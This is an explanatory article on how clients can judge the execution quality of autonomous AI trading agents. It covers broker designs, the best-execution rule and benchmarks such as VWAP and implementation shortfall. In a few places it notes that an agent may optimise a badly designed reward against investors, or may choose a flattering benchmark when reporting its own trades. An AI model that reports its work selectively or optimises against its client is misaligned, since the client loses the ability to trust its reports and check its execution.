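# Verifying How Well Autonomous AI Trading Agents Execute Orders for Their Clients

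## Trading agents, their clients and the idea of good execution

A trading agent is an AI system that decides on and submits orders for a client without the client approving each one. The client is the person or firm whose money is traded and who bears the result. Most of the agents that private investors use are general-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which the client connects to a brokerage account. Execution means turning a decision to trade into completed trades. Its quality depends mainly on the price, but also on how much of the order is completed and how soon. It doesn't depend on whether the investment idea was good, so checking an agent's execution is different from judging its stock picks. The two are hard to separate for a client who sees only an account balance.

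### From an instruction to a trade

Interactive Brokers, a large US online broker, announced its Autonomous Trading service in October 2026 with this example of what a client might tell an agent: "Each morning, trim any position above 10% of my portfolio back to 8%." Suppose the client's portfolio is worth $500,000 and includes 1,200 shares of a company trading at about $50. The holding is worth about $60,000, or 12% of the portfolio. To bring it down to 8%, or $40,000, the agent has to sell about 400 shares.

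The agent reads the account, works out the quantity and sends an order to the broker through a software interface. Several brokers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications call outside tools. Robinhood, a US retail broker, lists the tools it provides in *Trading with your agent*. One returns a snapshot of the portfolio, another returns live quotes and the previous closing price for up to 20 stocks, and others simulate, place or cancel an order. None of the listed tools lets the agent choose where the order goes. The broker chooses a trading venue, such as a stock exchange or a trading firm that buys customers' shares for its own account, and sends the order there. The venue finds a buyer or buys the shares itself, and the completed trade (a "fill") appears in the client's account.

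Judging the price of those 400 shares starts with the quotes in the market. The bid is the highest price a buyer is currently displaying, and the offer is the lowest price a seller is displaying. The gap between them is the spread, and the price halfway between them is the midpoint. Quotes differ between exchanges, so US markets use the national best bid and offer (NBBO), which is the highest bid and the lowest offer across all exchanges. If the NBBO for this stock is $49.98 bid and $50.02 offered, the midpoint is $50.00 and the spread is four cents. Traders usually state such small differences in basis points, which are hundredths of one percent. On a $50 share, one basis point is half a cent, so this spread is eight basis points.

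The agent can send a market order, which trades at once at the best price available. Selling at the bid of $49.98 gets the client two cents a share less than the midpoint, or $8 less in all. Or the agent can send a limit order, which sets the worst price the client will accept. It might offer the shares at $50.01 and wait. If a buyer accepts, the client gets three cents a share more than with the market order. If the stock falls first, the shares don't sell, and the client still has 12% of the portfolio in it.

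The size of an order also affects its price. If buyers at $49.98 want only 300 shares, and the next buyers are at $49.95, a market order for 400 sells at an average of a little over $49.97. The order has moved the price against the client, an effect known as market impact. This hardly matters for 400 shares of a heavily traded company, but it can be the largest cost of the trade for a pension fund selling 400,000. The usual remedy is to split the whole quantity (the parent order) into smaller child orders and send them over minutes or hours. That gives new buyers time to arrive, but it also exposes the client to price changes in the meantime.

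### Where quality is lost

The agent can make a mistake before it sends any order. If it values the holding at yesterday's close of $52 instead of today's $50, it will sell about 427 shares when 400 would be enough. It may also misread the instruction. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, an autonomous agent trades only inside an "AI Partition", a compartment of the account that the client funds with cash and into which existing positions cannot be moved. The agent can therefore trim, on its own authority, only shares that it bought there. This makes "my portfolio" ambiguous, because it could mean the partition or the whole account. A $6,000 holding is 12% of a $50,000 partition but just over 1% of a $500,000 account, so the agent should sell a third of the holding on the first reading and nothing on the second.

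Then there is the matter of when and how to submit the order. "Each morning" covers several hours, and spreads are often at their widest just after the market opens. The agent has to pick a minute, an order type and a size. Interactive Brokers allows market and limit orders, along with "stop" versions of each that become active only when the stock reaches a trigger price. All of them expire at the end of the day, so a limit order that finds no buyer leaves the holding untrimmed until the agent tries again. The broker also deliberately slows the rate at which an agent can submit orders, which limits how finely it can slice a large one. Delay can cost far more than the spread. If the stock slips from $50.00 to $49.75 while the agent is still gathering data, the client receives $100 less for the 400 shares. (It could as easily have risen, which is why one such episode is poor evidence of skill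 or the lack of it.)

Finally, the broker and the venue determine the price an order gets at a particular moment. The client's shares might sell at the displayed bid of $49.98 on one venue and at $49.99 on another. The extra cent is price improvement, the amount by which a fill beats the best displayed price, and it comes to $4 on this order. Regulators watch this link most closely, although it has the least money at stake in this example.

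### The duty of best execution

US brokers owe their customers a duty of best execution. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these brokers, sets out the duty in its rule *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*. A broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a security, so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". The broker cannot transfer this duty to anyone else.

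FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026), which opened a consultation on the guidance around this rule, traces the duty in part to the common law of agency, under which an agent must act in the principal's best interest. FINRA warns that obtaining the best displayed bid or offer (the NBBO) may not satisfy the duty, particularly on small orders. The duty requires diligence but does not guarantee a result, so a broker can meet it and still give a client a mediocre fill. Whether a broker was diligent depends on the facts, including how liquid the stock was, how large the order was and how many markets the broker checked. A broker that does not examine every order must compare venues at least once a quarter, stock by stock and order type by order type. FINRA includes in that comparison price improvement, the speed of execution, the chance that a limit order will fill, and any payment for order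 flow, which is money a trading firm pays the broker for sending it customers' orders.

A more serious limit for a client with a trading agent is that the broker's duty begins only when the broker receives the order. FINRA requires brokers to make every effort to fully and promptly execute a "marketable" order, which is one that can trade immediately. So if the agent sends a market order for 427 shares one minute after the opening, the broker does its job by filling all 427 quickly, at a good price for that minute. The broker is not in a position to judge whether the agent should have ordered 400 shares instead, or waited for the spread to narrow. A human broker who is given discretion over time and price has a duty to the client in how they use it, but here the client's own software exercises that discretion before the order reaches the broker.

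In 2026 it was unsettled who, if anyone, owed the client a duty for that earlier part. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. They asked whether a client's use of a third-party agent alters, limits or removes any of the broker's obligations, including best execution. They also asked whether the agents, or the firms behind them, would have to act in the user's best interest and keep records of their transactions. Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, confirmed in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that FINRA's rules still apply when brokers themselves use generative AI. An agent that the client chooses and connects is a different case because its developer is usually not a broker.

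### What brokers offered by late 2026

Retail brokers opened their accounts to agents within a few months of one another. Public, a US broker, began its rollout on 31 March 2026, according to Dharap (2026) in *Public Introduces AI Agents for Automated Portfolio Management*. Of these brokers' designs, Public's leaves the AI the least discretion. Under its *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the client types an instruction, the AI translates it into one or more confirmation screens, and the client checks and confirms them. The trades then recur, or execute when their conditions are met, without further approval. Public says an agent does only what the client tells it to do, as reported in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*. That holds as long as the confirmation screen captures what the client meant.

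Other brokers let clients connect their own agents to the trading system. Moomoo does this and starts clients with simulated money by default. Its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimated in a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times that agents could account for about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of 2026. This is an executive's forecast about his own product, but even half that share would be large for a service launched in April. Finance Magnates' *Moomoo Joins the Agentic Investing Club, a Month Behind eToro* describes a similar arrangement at eToro, where clients delegate trading to agents in sub-accounts with set budgets and risk limits.

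Robinhood has published the most about the scale of its agentic trading, which it launched on 27 May 2026 for shares only. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the client's accounts but can place trades only in a dedicated one. Robinhood (2026) reported that by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Finder cites a higher Robinhood figure, about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades, and notes that agents can now also trade options and crypto. One basis point on $1.6 billion is $160,000, which is a fair measure of what is at stake in execution at this one broker. That amount is small beside the gains and losses on the investments themselves, and it is spread over so many customers that few would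 notice it.

In September the company also announced Robinhood Agents, a version inside its own app for people who have never connected an AI model to anything. The client picks a model from one of several AI labs and sets a strategy and limits. By default the client must approve each trade, but they can switch this requirement off at any time. At the time of the announcement, the product was still "coming soon".

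Interactive Brokers moved more cautiously. Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*, published within days of Robinhood's launch, describes a system in which the AI could only draft an instruction, and the client reviewed it and decided whether to submit it. Autonomous Trading removed that step in October. The service is limited to individual accounts without borrowing, and it excludes short selling, penny stocks and fractional shares. Clients must first complete at least ten trades over two weeks in the older mode, approving each order themselves. These trades give the client some practice with the tool but don't test the agent, because the conditions set no standard of execution for them.

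In Britain, new clients can still use only the older mode, in which they approve each order. On the UK version of *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, Interactive Brokers states that AI instructions never become orders automatically and that its British arm is not taking new sign-ups for autonomous trading. It plans to offer the service through its Irish arm. A client who approves each order sees the quantity and order type before it is placed, and can catch the 427-share mistake by checking the arithmetic. Approval helps less with timing, and may make it worse, because the market moves while the order waits for review.

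Professional trading desks are further behind in adopting agents, or warier of them. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. For now, private investors hand over their orders most freely, though they are the least equipped to check the results.

### Who bears the risk

The brokers' terms put the risk on the client. Robinhood (2026) states that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the third-party agents that clients connect, and that the client assumes all risk for the orders they place. Interactive Brokers does not review what the AI platforms produce and holds the client responsible for every order from the account. It also states that cutting off an agent's access does not cancel orders that are already pending or partly filled.

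Public is the most explicit about execution. It gives no warning before a trade and does not guarantee that one will happen at any specific time or price. The client must review completed trades promptly and act immediately to limit the loss if one looks wrong. The agreement excludes liability for several kinds of damage and caps liability for the rest at what the client paid for the service in the preceding twelve months.

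In exchange, brokers help clients contain the agent. The separate account limits how much the agent can lose, the broker notifies the client when the agent trades, and the client can disconnect it. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood's support staff can also compare what the client asked for with what the agent did. That would show whether the agent sold the right stock, but not whether it sold at a good moment, because "trim to 8%" doesn't define a good moment.

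These terms reflect the brokers' view that the client is legally a self-directed investor who happens to be using a tool. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, doubts that the legal position will stay so simple. A broker that supports connections to a particular AI tool may seem to have approved it, and would then have to consider how far to test it, perhaps including the outcomes it achieves. Carolan also points to a "know your agent" framework for AI agents that make payments, which was raised in a paper co-written by the head of innovation at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A firm using it would establish whom the agent acts for, what it has authority to do, what records exist of its actions, and who is liable, which Carolan expects to be the hard part.

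### What the client cannot see

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent who knows more about what was done and may have somewhat different goals. Landowners long ago faced this problem with their stewards, and it does not require the agent to be human.

In the example, the client gets a notification that the agent sold 400 shares at $49.97, and the balance shows $19,988 more in cash. Both figures are accurate, but the client can't tell from them whether the bid had been $50.05 ten minutes earlier, or whether a limit order at $50.01 would have found a buyer. The account shows fills and balances but not the alternatives that the agent passed over. Anyone with historical quotes can look up the bid at 9:45, but there is no record of how the market would have responded to an order that the agent never sent.

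Poor fills may come from incompetence or from aims that differ from the client's, and the two look alike from the outside. A language model earns no commission, but its developers trained it toward some objective. Ruppert lists badly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents, since an agent may optimize for decisions that hurt investors. The same list includes the difficulty of tracing an outcome back through many steps of an agent's reasoning. The firms around the agent also have interests. Carolan observes that a broker that charges per transaction has reason to welcome an agent that runs around the clock and so trades more than a person with a job would.

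Much of what the client does learn may come from the agent itself. One investor in the article carried by the Hindustan Times, Colin Edsman, runs a team of Claude agents in a Robinhood account. One scans the market for promising stocks, another checks open positions before the close, and a third writes the weekly performance report. Edsman can check the fills in that report against the broker's activity feed, but he can't use the feed to check any claim that the trades were well timed. Another investor, Dean Ahrens, told the newspaper about an account at Public that had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, with one options trade returning more than 500%. If the agent had overpaid for those options by 5%, the trade would still have returned more than 470%, and the account balance would not have revealed the overpayment.

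## How an execution is scored

To detect an overpayment like the one imagined for Ahrens's options, a client needs a second price to set beside the price paid. That second price is the benchmark, and the difference between the two is slippage:

Slippage on a purchase = average price paid − benchmark price

Slippage on a sale = benchmark price − average price received

With these signs, a positive number is always a cost. Dividing by the benchmark turns cents per share into basis points, so a $5 stock can be compared with a $500 one. Most measures in use are versions of this subtraction, and the benchmark determines whose decisions the result covers. *Trading/transaction cost analysis (TCA)* (Hasbrouck, 2018) sorts benchmarks by when they become known: before the trade (a quote or the previous close), during it (an average of market prices) or afterwards (for example, the midpoint five minutes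 later).

### A small order and the quoted prices

For an order small enough to trade at once, the natural benchmark is the quote at that moment. *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (Schwarz, Barber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock with a best bid of $258.80 and a best offer of $258.90. The quoted spread is 10 cents and the midpoint is $258.85. A client who sends a market order to buy can expect to pay $258.90. If the order fills at $258.87, the price improvement is three cents, or 30% of the spread.

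The effective spread measures the same fill from the midpoint:

Effective spread on a purchase = 2 × (price paid − midpoint)

E/Q = effective spread ÷ quoted spread

The effective spread doubles the fill's distance from the midpoint because the quoted spread covers both a purchase and a sale, and the fill is only one of these. Here the client paid two cents over the midpoint, so the effective spread is four cents and E/Q is 0.4. A fill at the midpoint would score 0, and a fill at the displayed offer would score 1. Price improvement and E/Q carry the same information, since twice the price improvement (as a share of the quoted spread) plus E/Q always equals 1, in this case 0.6 + 0.4.

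Hasbrouck also splits the distance from the midpoint into two parts, using the midpoint five minutes later. Suppose a client buys at $10.40 when the midpoint is $10.35, and five minutes later the midpoint is $10.37. The client paid five cents over the original midpoint. Two of those cents match the midpoint's rise and count as the trade's impact. The other three are roughly what the dealer on the other side earned.

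E/Q works well for comparing brokers or venues that receive similar orders at the same time. It is a poor measure of an agent that chooses when to trade, because it divides by the quoted spread. An agent that buys just after the opening, when the spread is 10 cents, and gets an E/Q of 0.4 has paid two cents over the midpoint. If it had waited until the spread narrowed to one cent and paid the full offer, it would have had a worse E/Q of 1 but paid only half a cent over the midpoint.

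### A larger order and the market average

Most of the difficulty in scoring comes from orders that take time to fill. Suppose a client decides at 9:50 to buy 10,000 shares of a stock whose midpoint is $50.00, and tells the agent to finish by noon. The agent gathers data and submits the parent order at 10:00, when the midpoint has risen to $50.04. It then buys 8,000 shares in pieces at an average of $50.10 and leaves 2,000 unbought. At noon the price is $50.30.

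The arrival price is the midpoint when the order reaches the party being judged. The midpoint was $50.00 when the client's instruction reached the agent, so the agent's slippage on the shares it bought is 10 cents, or 20 basis points. The midpoint had risen to $50.04 when the order reached the broker, so the broker's slippage is 6 cents, or 12 basis points.

Part of that cost has nothing to do with skill, because the stock was rising all morning and every buyer paid more as time went on. The usual way to allow for this is to compare the agent with the other people trading. The volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is the total money that changed hands in the market over a period divided by the total shares. The time-weighted average price (TWAP) gives each interval the same weight, however much trading took place in it. The morning might have gone like this:

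| Half-hour from | Market's average price | Market volume | Agent bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $50.06 | 90,000 | 2,000 |
| 10:30 | $50.10 | 90,000 | 4,000 |
| 11:00 | $50.14 | 60,000 | 2,000 |
| 11:30 | $50.22 | 60,000 | 0 |

The VWAP is $50.12 and the TWAP is $50.13. The agent's average of $50.10 beats the VWAP by 4 basis points and the TWAP by 6.

Genet and Inzirillo (2025), in *LEMs*, attribute the appeal of VWAP to the fact that the volume-weighted deviations from it add up to zero across all the trades in a period, so anyone who beats the average does so at the expense of someone who falls short of it. Institutions now commonly give brokers "VWAP orders", whose only aim is to come close to that average.

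The best evidence for preferring VWAP comes from *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry* (Hu, 2004). Using institutional trading records, Hu measured cost from the previous day's close and split it into the market's movement from that close to the VWAP and the trader's result against the VWAP. The market's movement alone accounted for 90.4% of the variation in cost, and the trader's result alone for 5.7%, so the cost of a trade could be estimated quite accurately without knowing what price the trader got. Hu concludes that benchmarks set before trading are right for measuring what an investment strategy costs to carry out, and VWAP for judging the trader.

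That conclusion holds less well for an autonomous agent. Many of the institutions in Hu's data did not record the time of day, so the benchmark was a price from the day before. A midpoint taken minutes before the first fill would have included much less unrelated price movement. Hu's traders also had a fixed period, usually a day, in which to fill an order. An agent that the client allows to choose between trading at ten and trading at two is responsible for some of the movement that VWAP removes. VWAP also includes the agent's own trades. This hardly matters when the agent trades 8,000 of 300,000 shares, but an agent that did all the buying in a thinly traded stock would match the VWAP exactly, however far it had pushed up the price.

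### Unbought shares and the full shortfall

None of these averages includes the 2,000 shares the agent didn't buy. The simplest correction is to report the completion rate, the quantity traded divided by the quantity ordered, which is 80% here. This shows how much of the order was left unfilled, but not what that cost the client.

Hasbrouck shows why the cost of unfilled orders matters with a hedge fund that tries 100 market orders and 100 limit orders in a stock with a 10-cent spread. All the market orders fill, at five cents above the midpoint, while the limit orders that fill get a price five cents below it. The fund concludes that it should use more limit orders, but a limit order to buy tends to go unfilled when the price rises, which is when the client most needs the shares. To account for this, Hasbrouck assumes that the client buys any unfilled shares at the close. In another of his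 examples, a limit order at $50.00 saves 10 cents against the midpoint if it fills, but costs $1.90 if it doesn't, because the stock closes at $52, so one unfilled order cancels the savings from 19 filled ones.

*The Implementation Shortfall* (Perold, 1988) gave the standard name to a measure that covers all of this. The measure compares the real portfolio with a paper one, in which the whole order trades instantly and at no cost, at the price when the investor decided to trade. Leinweber (2002), in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, credits the idea to an earlier article by Treynor and gives an example. Between 1979 and 1991, the paper portfolio of the Value Line newsletter returned 26.2% a year, while the real fund that followed its recommendations returned 16.1%. Leinweber attributes the difference to the cost of implementation. But a real fund also charges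 fees and holds some cash, so trading probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Researchers who test AI trading agents still often report results close to those of the paper portfolio. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 studies in which an agent's orders fed into a simulated or real market, and only 47 of them explicitly stated their transaction costs.

For a purchase, the formula is:

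Implementation shortfall = shares bought × (average price paid − decision price) + shares not bought × (final price − decision price) + fees

The CFA Study Guide's *Trade Cost Measurement* divides the total, as practitioners usually do, into the cost of delay before the order reaches the market, the cost of trading, the cost of the missed shares, and fees. With no commission, the client's order comes out as follows:

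| Part | Calculation | Cost | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 8,000 × ($50.04 − $50.00) | $320 | 6.4 |
| Trading | 8,000 × ($50.10 − $50.04) | $480 | 9.6 |
| Missed shares | 2,000 × ($50.30 − $50.00) | $600 | 12.0 |
| Total | | $1,400 | 28.0 |

The basis points are measured against the $500,000 the client set out to invest. The split between delay and missed shares is a convention. An auditor who charged the delay to all 10,000 shares would put the delay at $400 and the missed shares at $520, with the same total. The parts can also be negative. If the stock had fallen to $49.80 by noon, the missed shares would have counted as a $400 gain, though the agent would deserve no credit for failing to buy them.

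So the same order cost 28 basis points by one measure and beat the market by 4 on another. Both figures are correct, and the last half-hour explains most of the disagreement. The agent did well against the VWAP partly because it stopped buying when the stock became expensive, while the rest of the market carried on. Had it bought the last 2,000 shares at $50.22, its average would have risen to $50.124, slightly worse than the VWAP. But the shortfall would have fallen to $1,240, because the client would have had all the shares before the price reached $50.30. (This ignores the impact of the extra buying.)

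The broker's figures leave out the $320 delay cost. Under the SEC's definition in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the effective spread is measured from the midpoint at the time of order receipt, which for this order is $50.04. This is reasonable because the broker had no part in what happened between 9:50 and 10:00, but a client who relies on the broker's statistics won't see the delay. Neither the broker nor the exchange has a record of when the client made the decision, so that time stamp has to come from the client or the agent.

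### Trading quickly or slowly

A shortfall of 28 basis points may be good or bad, depending on how fast the client wanted the shares. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) showed how to calculate the trade-off between market impact and the risk of waiting, and its method still underlies much of the field.

In their model, the price wanders at random with no tendency to rise or fall, and the client's own sales push it down in two ways. Permanent impact lowers the price for the rest of the order. Temporary impact lowers it only for the shares sold in the current period, and grows with the speed of selling. Every schedule therefore has an expected cost, E, and a variance, V, which measures how widely the actual cost may spread around E. The best schedule is the one that minimizes

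E + λV

where λ (lambda) expresses how much the client dislikes uncertainty. At λ = 0 the client cares only about the average cost, and a larger λ calls for faster trading.

Their numerical example is the sale of one million shares at $50 within five days, in a stock that trades five million shares a day and has an annual volatility of 30%. From their formulas and parameters, three possible schedules work out like this:

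| Schedule | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 shares each day | $662,500 | about $1,041,000 |
| 458,000 on the first day, tapering to 62,000 on the fifth | about $911,000 | about $603,000 |
| Everything on the first day | $2,562,500 | 0 |

The middle schedule is optimal for a client with a λ of one in a million, who would pay a dollar to reduce the variance by a million squared dollars. That client accepts about $249,000 of extra expected cost and in exchange removes more than 40% of the uncertainty. (The zero in the bottom row is a simplification, because the model ignores price changes within the first day.)

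Almgren and Chriss also show that the slowest schedule is never optimal for a client who minds risk at all, because trading slightly faster reduces the variance noticeably and adds almost nothing to the expected cost. How much faster to trade depends on λ, which makes scoring an agent difficult because few clients have ever stated a λ or would know how to. An agent that sells everything on the first day will always have a much worse average shortfall than one that takes all week, even though it may have done just what a risk-averse client wanted. A fair comparison therefore also needs either an instruction about urgency or a measure of how much the costs varied.

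### Allowing for a difficult order

Size and volatility also make some orders more expensive than others, whatever the agent does. Scoring can take this into account by subtracting a modeled cost, meaning the cost a competent trader would expect to pay on the same order. The usual starting point is the square-root rule for market impact:

Impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

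Daily volatility is the typical size of the stock's price movement in a day, and c is a constant estimated from past trades. Because of the square root, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, but its total dollar cost is eight times as high.

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls the rule arguably one of the most robust empirical findings of the last 30 years, and the evidence for its shape is strong. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identified individual trading accounts, so they could piece together parent orders from successive child orders by the same trader. Across 2,299 sets of stock data, the exponent averaged 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root, and simulations suggested that the small difference came from the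 limited sample. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) found the same shape in 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The freely estimated exponent was 0.50, with a wide margin of error from 0.32 to 0.66.

Suppose the stock in the client's order trades a million shares a day and has a daily volatility of 2%, or 200 basis points. The order is 1% of daily volume, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. With Sato and Kanazawa's average c of 0.84, the expected impact is 0.84 × 200 × 0.1, or about 17 basis points. This is how far the order moves the midpoint from start to finish. The client pays less than this on average because the early shares trade before most of the movement has happened. If the agent buys at an even pace and the price climbs along the same square-root curve, the average cost is two-thirds of the final movement, or 11 basis points.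 Half of a one-cent spread adds 1 basis point, for a total of 12.

The agent's purchases cost 12 basis points, measured from the moment of submission, which is close to the modeled cost. (For 8,000 shares alone, the modeled cost would be 11.) The same 12 basis points would be a bad result in a stock that trades 100 million shares a day with a volatility of 1%, where the modeled cost of this order is less than 2.

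The least reliable part of the formula is c. Vasaikar's estimate for Apple was 0.69, but the data did not identify traders, so some of the "orders" probably combined several people's trades. Halving the figure to correct for this gives 0.34. When Sato and Kanazawa fitted the rule trader by trader instead of stock by stock, their average c was 1.5. With a c of 0.34, the expected cost of the client's order is between 5 and 6 basis points and the agent looks poor, while with 1.5 it is 21 and the agent looks excellent. Estimates from different markets and methods aren't interchangeable, and the modeled cost becomes less reliable the more the orders used to estimate c differ from the order being scored. The formula also has no term for the time an order takes, so it can't account for urgency, which is central to Almgren and Chriss's model.

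Even with the right c, the rule describes an average over many orders. de Witt and Pakkanen (2026), in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation*, fitted a square-root impact model to minute-by-minute data on more than 400 US stocks and reported that it explained a little over 2% of the variation in returns in data not used to fit it. That was enough to build a useful simulator, but on any one order, chance price movements will be much larger than the modeled cost. A deeper obstacle, Leinweber points out, is that nobody can observe the true cost of a trade, which is the difference between the price paid and the price that would have prevailed without the trade. That second price is unknown, so each benchmark is a substitute for it.

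### Matching the measure to the instruction

The right substitute depends on what the client asked for. With an order such as "Buy 20 shares now", there is little to judge except the price at that moment, so effective spread and E/Q cover nearly everything, and they mostly reflect the work of the broker and the venue. If the client wants the shares because they expect the price to rise, the main risks are delay and shares left unbought, and only implementation shortfall includes both. VWAP suits a client who is in no hurry and wants a fair share of the day's prices, as when rebalancing a pension portfolio, as long as the agent completes the order. TWAP suits the same client when volume figures are unreliable or one huge trade could dominate the VWAP. Hu notes that index funds sometimes use the closing price because the index itself is calculated from it.

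An instruction such as "buy at $49.90 or below" needs different treatment because the client chose the limit. If the stock never trades that low, the missed shares result from the client's decision. The agent is at fault only if the price reaches $49.90 and the agent still fails to buy.

The timing of the choice also matters. Hasbrouck describes an imaginary hedge fund whose manager picks Microsoft and whose trader buys it at $65.49 and sells it days later at $65.80. Both claim credit for the profit of 31 cents a share. Measured from the previous day's closing prices, the manager lost five cents and the trader made 36. Measured from the opening prices on the same days, the manager lost 70 cents and the trader made $1.01. The trades are the same in both cases, and each pair of figures adds up to 31 cents.

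The client's order for 8,000 shares leaves just as much room to choose a benchmark. The shares cost 20 basis points more than the decision price and 12 more than the price at submission, but 4 less than the VWAP, 6 less than the TWAP and 40 less than the price at noon. An agent that chooses its benchmark while writing its report can find a flattering one for almost any morning. It can do this without intending to mislead anyone, since "I paid less than the current price" is a natural thing to write when a stock has gone up.

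The client can prevent this by specifying, before the first trade, the benchmark, when measurement starts, the deadline, how to treat unbought shares and, if a modeled cost will be used, the formula and its value of c. For this order, two sentences would have been enough: "Buy 10,000 shares by noon. Measure the cost from the midpoint when you receive this message, and value any shares you haven't bought at the midpoint at noon."

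## What a client can infer from results alone

Suppose a client fixes the benchmark, starting time and deadline before the first trade, and receives an accurate slippage figure for every order. The client still doesn't know why the agent bought at 10:40 rather than 10:10, or what else it could have done. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly as it arises with employees, insurance customers and fund managers. Their work suggests that a client can learn less from the figures than most people would expect.

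### Luck, skill and extra information

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models a principal who sees the outcome of an agent's work but not the work itself. The outcome depends partly on the agent's action and partly on chance. One example is a machine repairman, whose effort affects how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. A machine can fail early after careful work or run for years after careless work, so an owner who sees only the running time can't be sure how careful the repairman was. Similarly, a client who sees only that a purchase cost 12 basis points can't be sure how well the agent executed it, because the cost also depends on market conditions that morning.

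A few results are enough to show that the agent performed badly. Holmstrom discusses a case in which chance can move the result only within a fixed range, so a result below that range proves the agent did too little. Similarly, an agent that sells 427 shares when told to sell 400, or pays more than the client's limit, has made a mistake whatever the market was doing. Ordinary slippage doesn't prove a mistake in this way, because there is no fixed limit on how much of it chance can cause.

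Most of the time, then, the client needs more information, and Holmstrom's main result identifies which information is worth having. Suppose the machine also contains a component that the repairman can't affect, and the owner can find out which component failed. An early failure of that component says little against the repairman. Holmstrom proved that such a signal has value if, and only if, it is informative, meaning that it adds something about the agent's action to what the outcome already reveals. A signal y is uninformative when the probability of seeing outcome x and signal y after action a splits into two factors:

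f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

The action a appears only in the second factor, together with x, so once the principal knows x, learning y doesn't change any conclusion about a.

Restating a trading agent's slippage in dollars adds no information about how well it executed the order. The market's movement while the order was open does add information, even though the agent didn't cause it, because a cost of 12 basis points on a buy order looks better if the stock rose by 40 basis points than if it stood still. The times of the child orders, the spread at each time and the agent's canceled orders can also be informative.

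*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes this as the result that economists consider the most robust in the field. "Valuable" means only that the principal and the agent could both do better under a contract that used the signal, before counting what the signal costs. The theorem doesn't quantify the improvement. It also assumes an agent who dislikes effort and risk, which is more plausible for the firm behind a trading agent than for the language model. Whatever the agent's preferences, a client can learn from a signal only if its probability, given the outcome, depends on how the agent acted.

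### How many orders a comparison takes

Even when an agent's skill is constant and its reports are honest, a client needs a long time to detect that skill from results. Suppose two agents handle similar orders and one costs the client 1 basis point less on average. Slippage on a single order varies far more than that, with a standard deviation of, say, 50 basis points. Averaging over n orders per agent reduces the variation, so that the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 50 × √(2/n) basis points.

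A conventional test reports a difference when the gap is at least 1.96 times this figure, which keeps false alarms to 5% when the agents are equally good. For an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84, or 2.8 times the figure in all. Solving for n gives:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 50² ÷ 1² = 39,200 orders for each agent

A client who gave each agent ten orders every trading day would need more than 15 years to tell from results alone which one executes better. By then, at $20,000 an order, the worse agent would have cost the client about $78,400 more than the better one. The developers would probably have replaced both models long before that, and the client would have to start again.

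Pairing the orders helps a great deal. If the client gives both agents the same order at the same time, any movement in the market affects both and largely cancels out. Suppose the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 basis points. The formula loses its factor of 2, because there is now only one average, and the client needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 1² = 784 pairs. The numbers fall quickly as the difference between the agents grows:

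| True difference | Separate orders, each agent | Paired orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bp | 39,200 | 784 |
| 2 bp | 9,800 | 196 |
| 5 bp | 1,568 | 32 |
| 10 bp | 392 | 8 |

(The last figure is too optimistic because the formula is unreliable for so few orders.) A client can therefore hope to identify a very bad agent within a few months, but not to rank two decent ones.

An informative signal works in much the same way as pairing. If the market's movement accounts for 90% of the variance in slippage, subtracting it reduces the number of orders needed from 39,200 to 3,920. This quantifies the signal's value, which Holmstrom's theorem doesn't do. The client can safely subtract the movement only if its effect on slippage was luck. If the agent chose when to trade, part of that effect came from the agent's choice.

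The calculation also assumes that orders are independent, which makes the requirement too low. Ten purchases made on the same morning all get worse prices if the market rises. If the results of every pair have a correlation of 0.2, the ten contain about as much information as 3.6 independent orders, and the requirement rises from 39,200 orders to about 110,000.

No ordinary client will reach these sample sizes alone, but a broker might. Robinhood reported 150,000 agentic accounts in September 2026, and one order from each of about half of them would supply both samples. However, clients choose their own agents, so those who prefer different models may also trade different stocks at different times of day, and a large sample doesn't remove such differences.

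### How a good record can hide rare losses

All these calculations assume that a client will soon see how much slippage typically varies. That assumption can fail when large losses are rare. Foster and Young (2010) showed in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that a fund manager with no skill can reproduce a skilled manager's record for years by accepting a small chance of losing everything.

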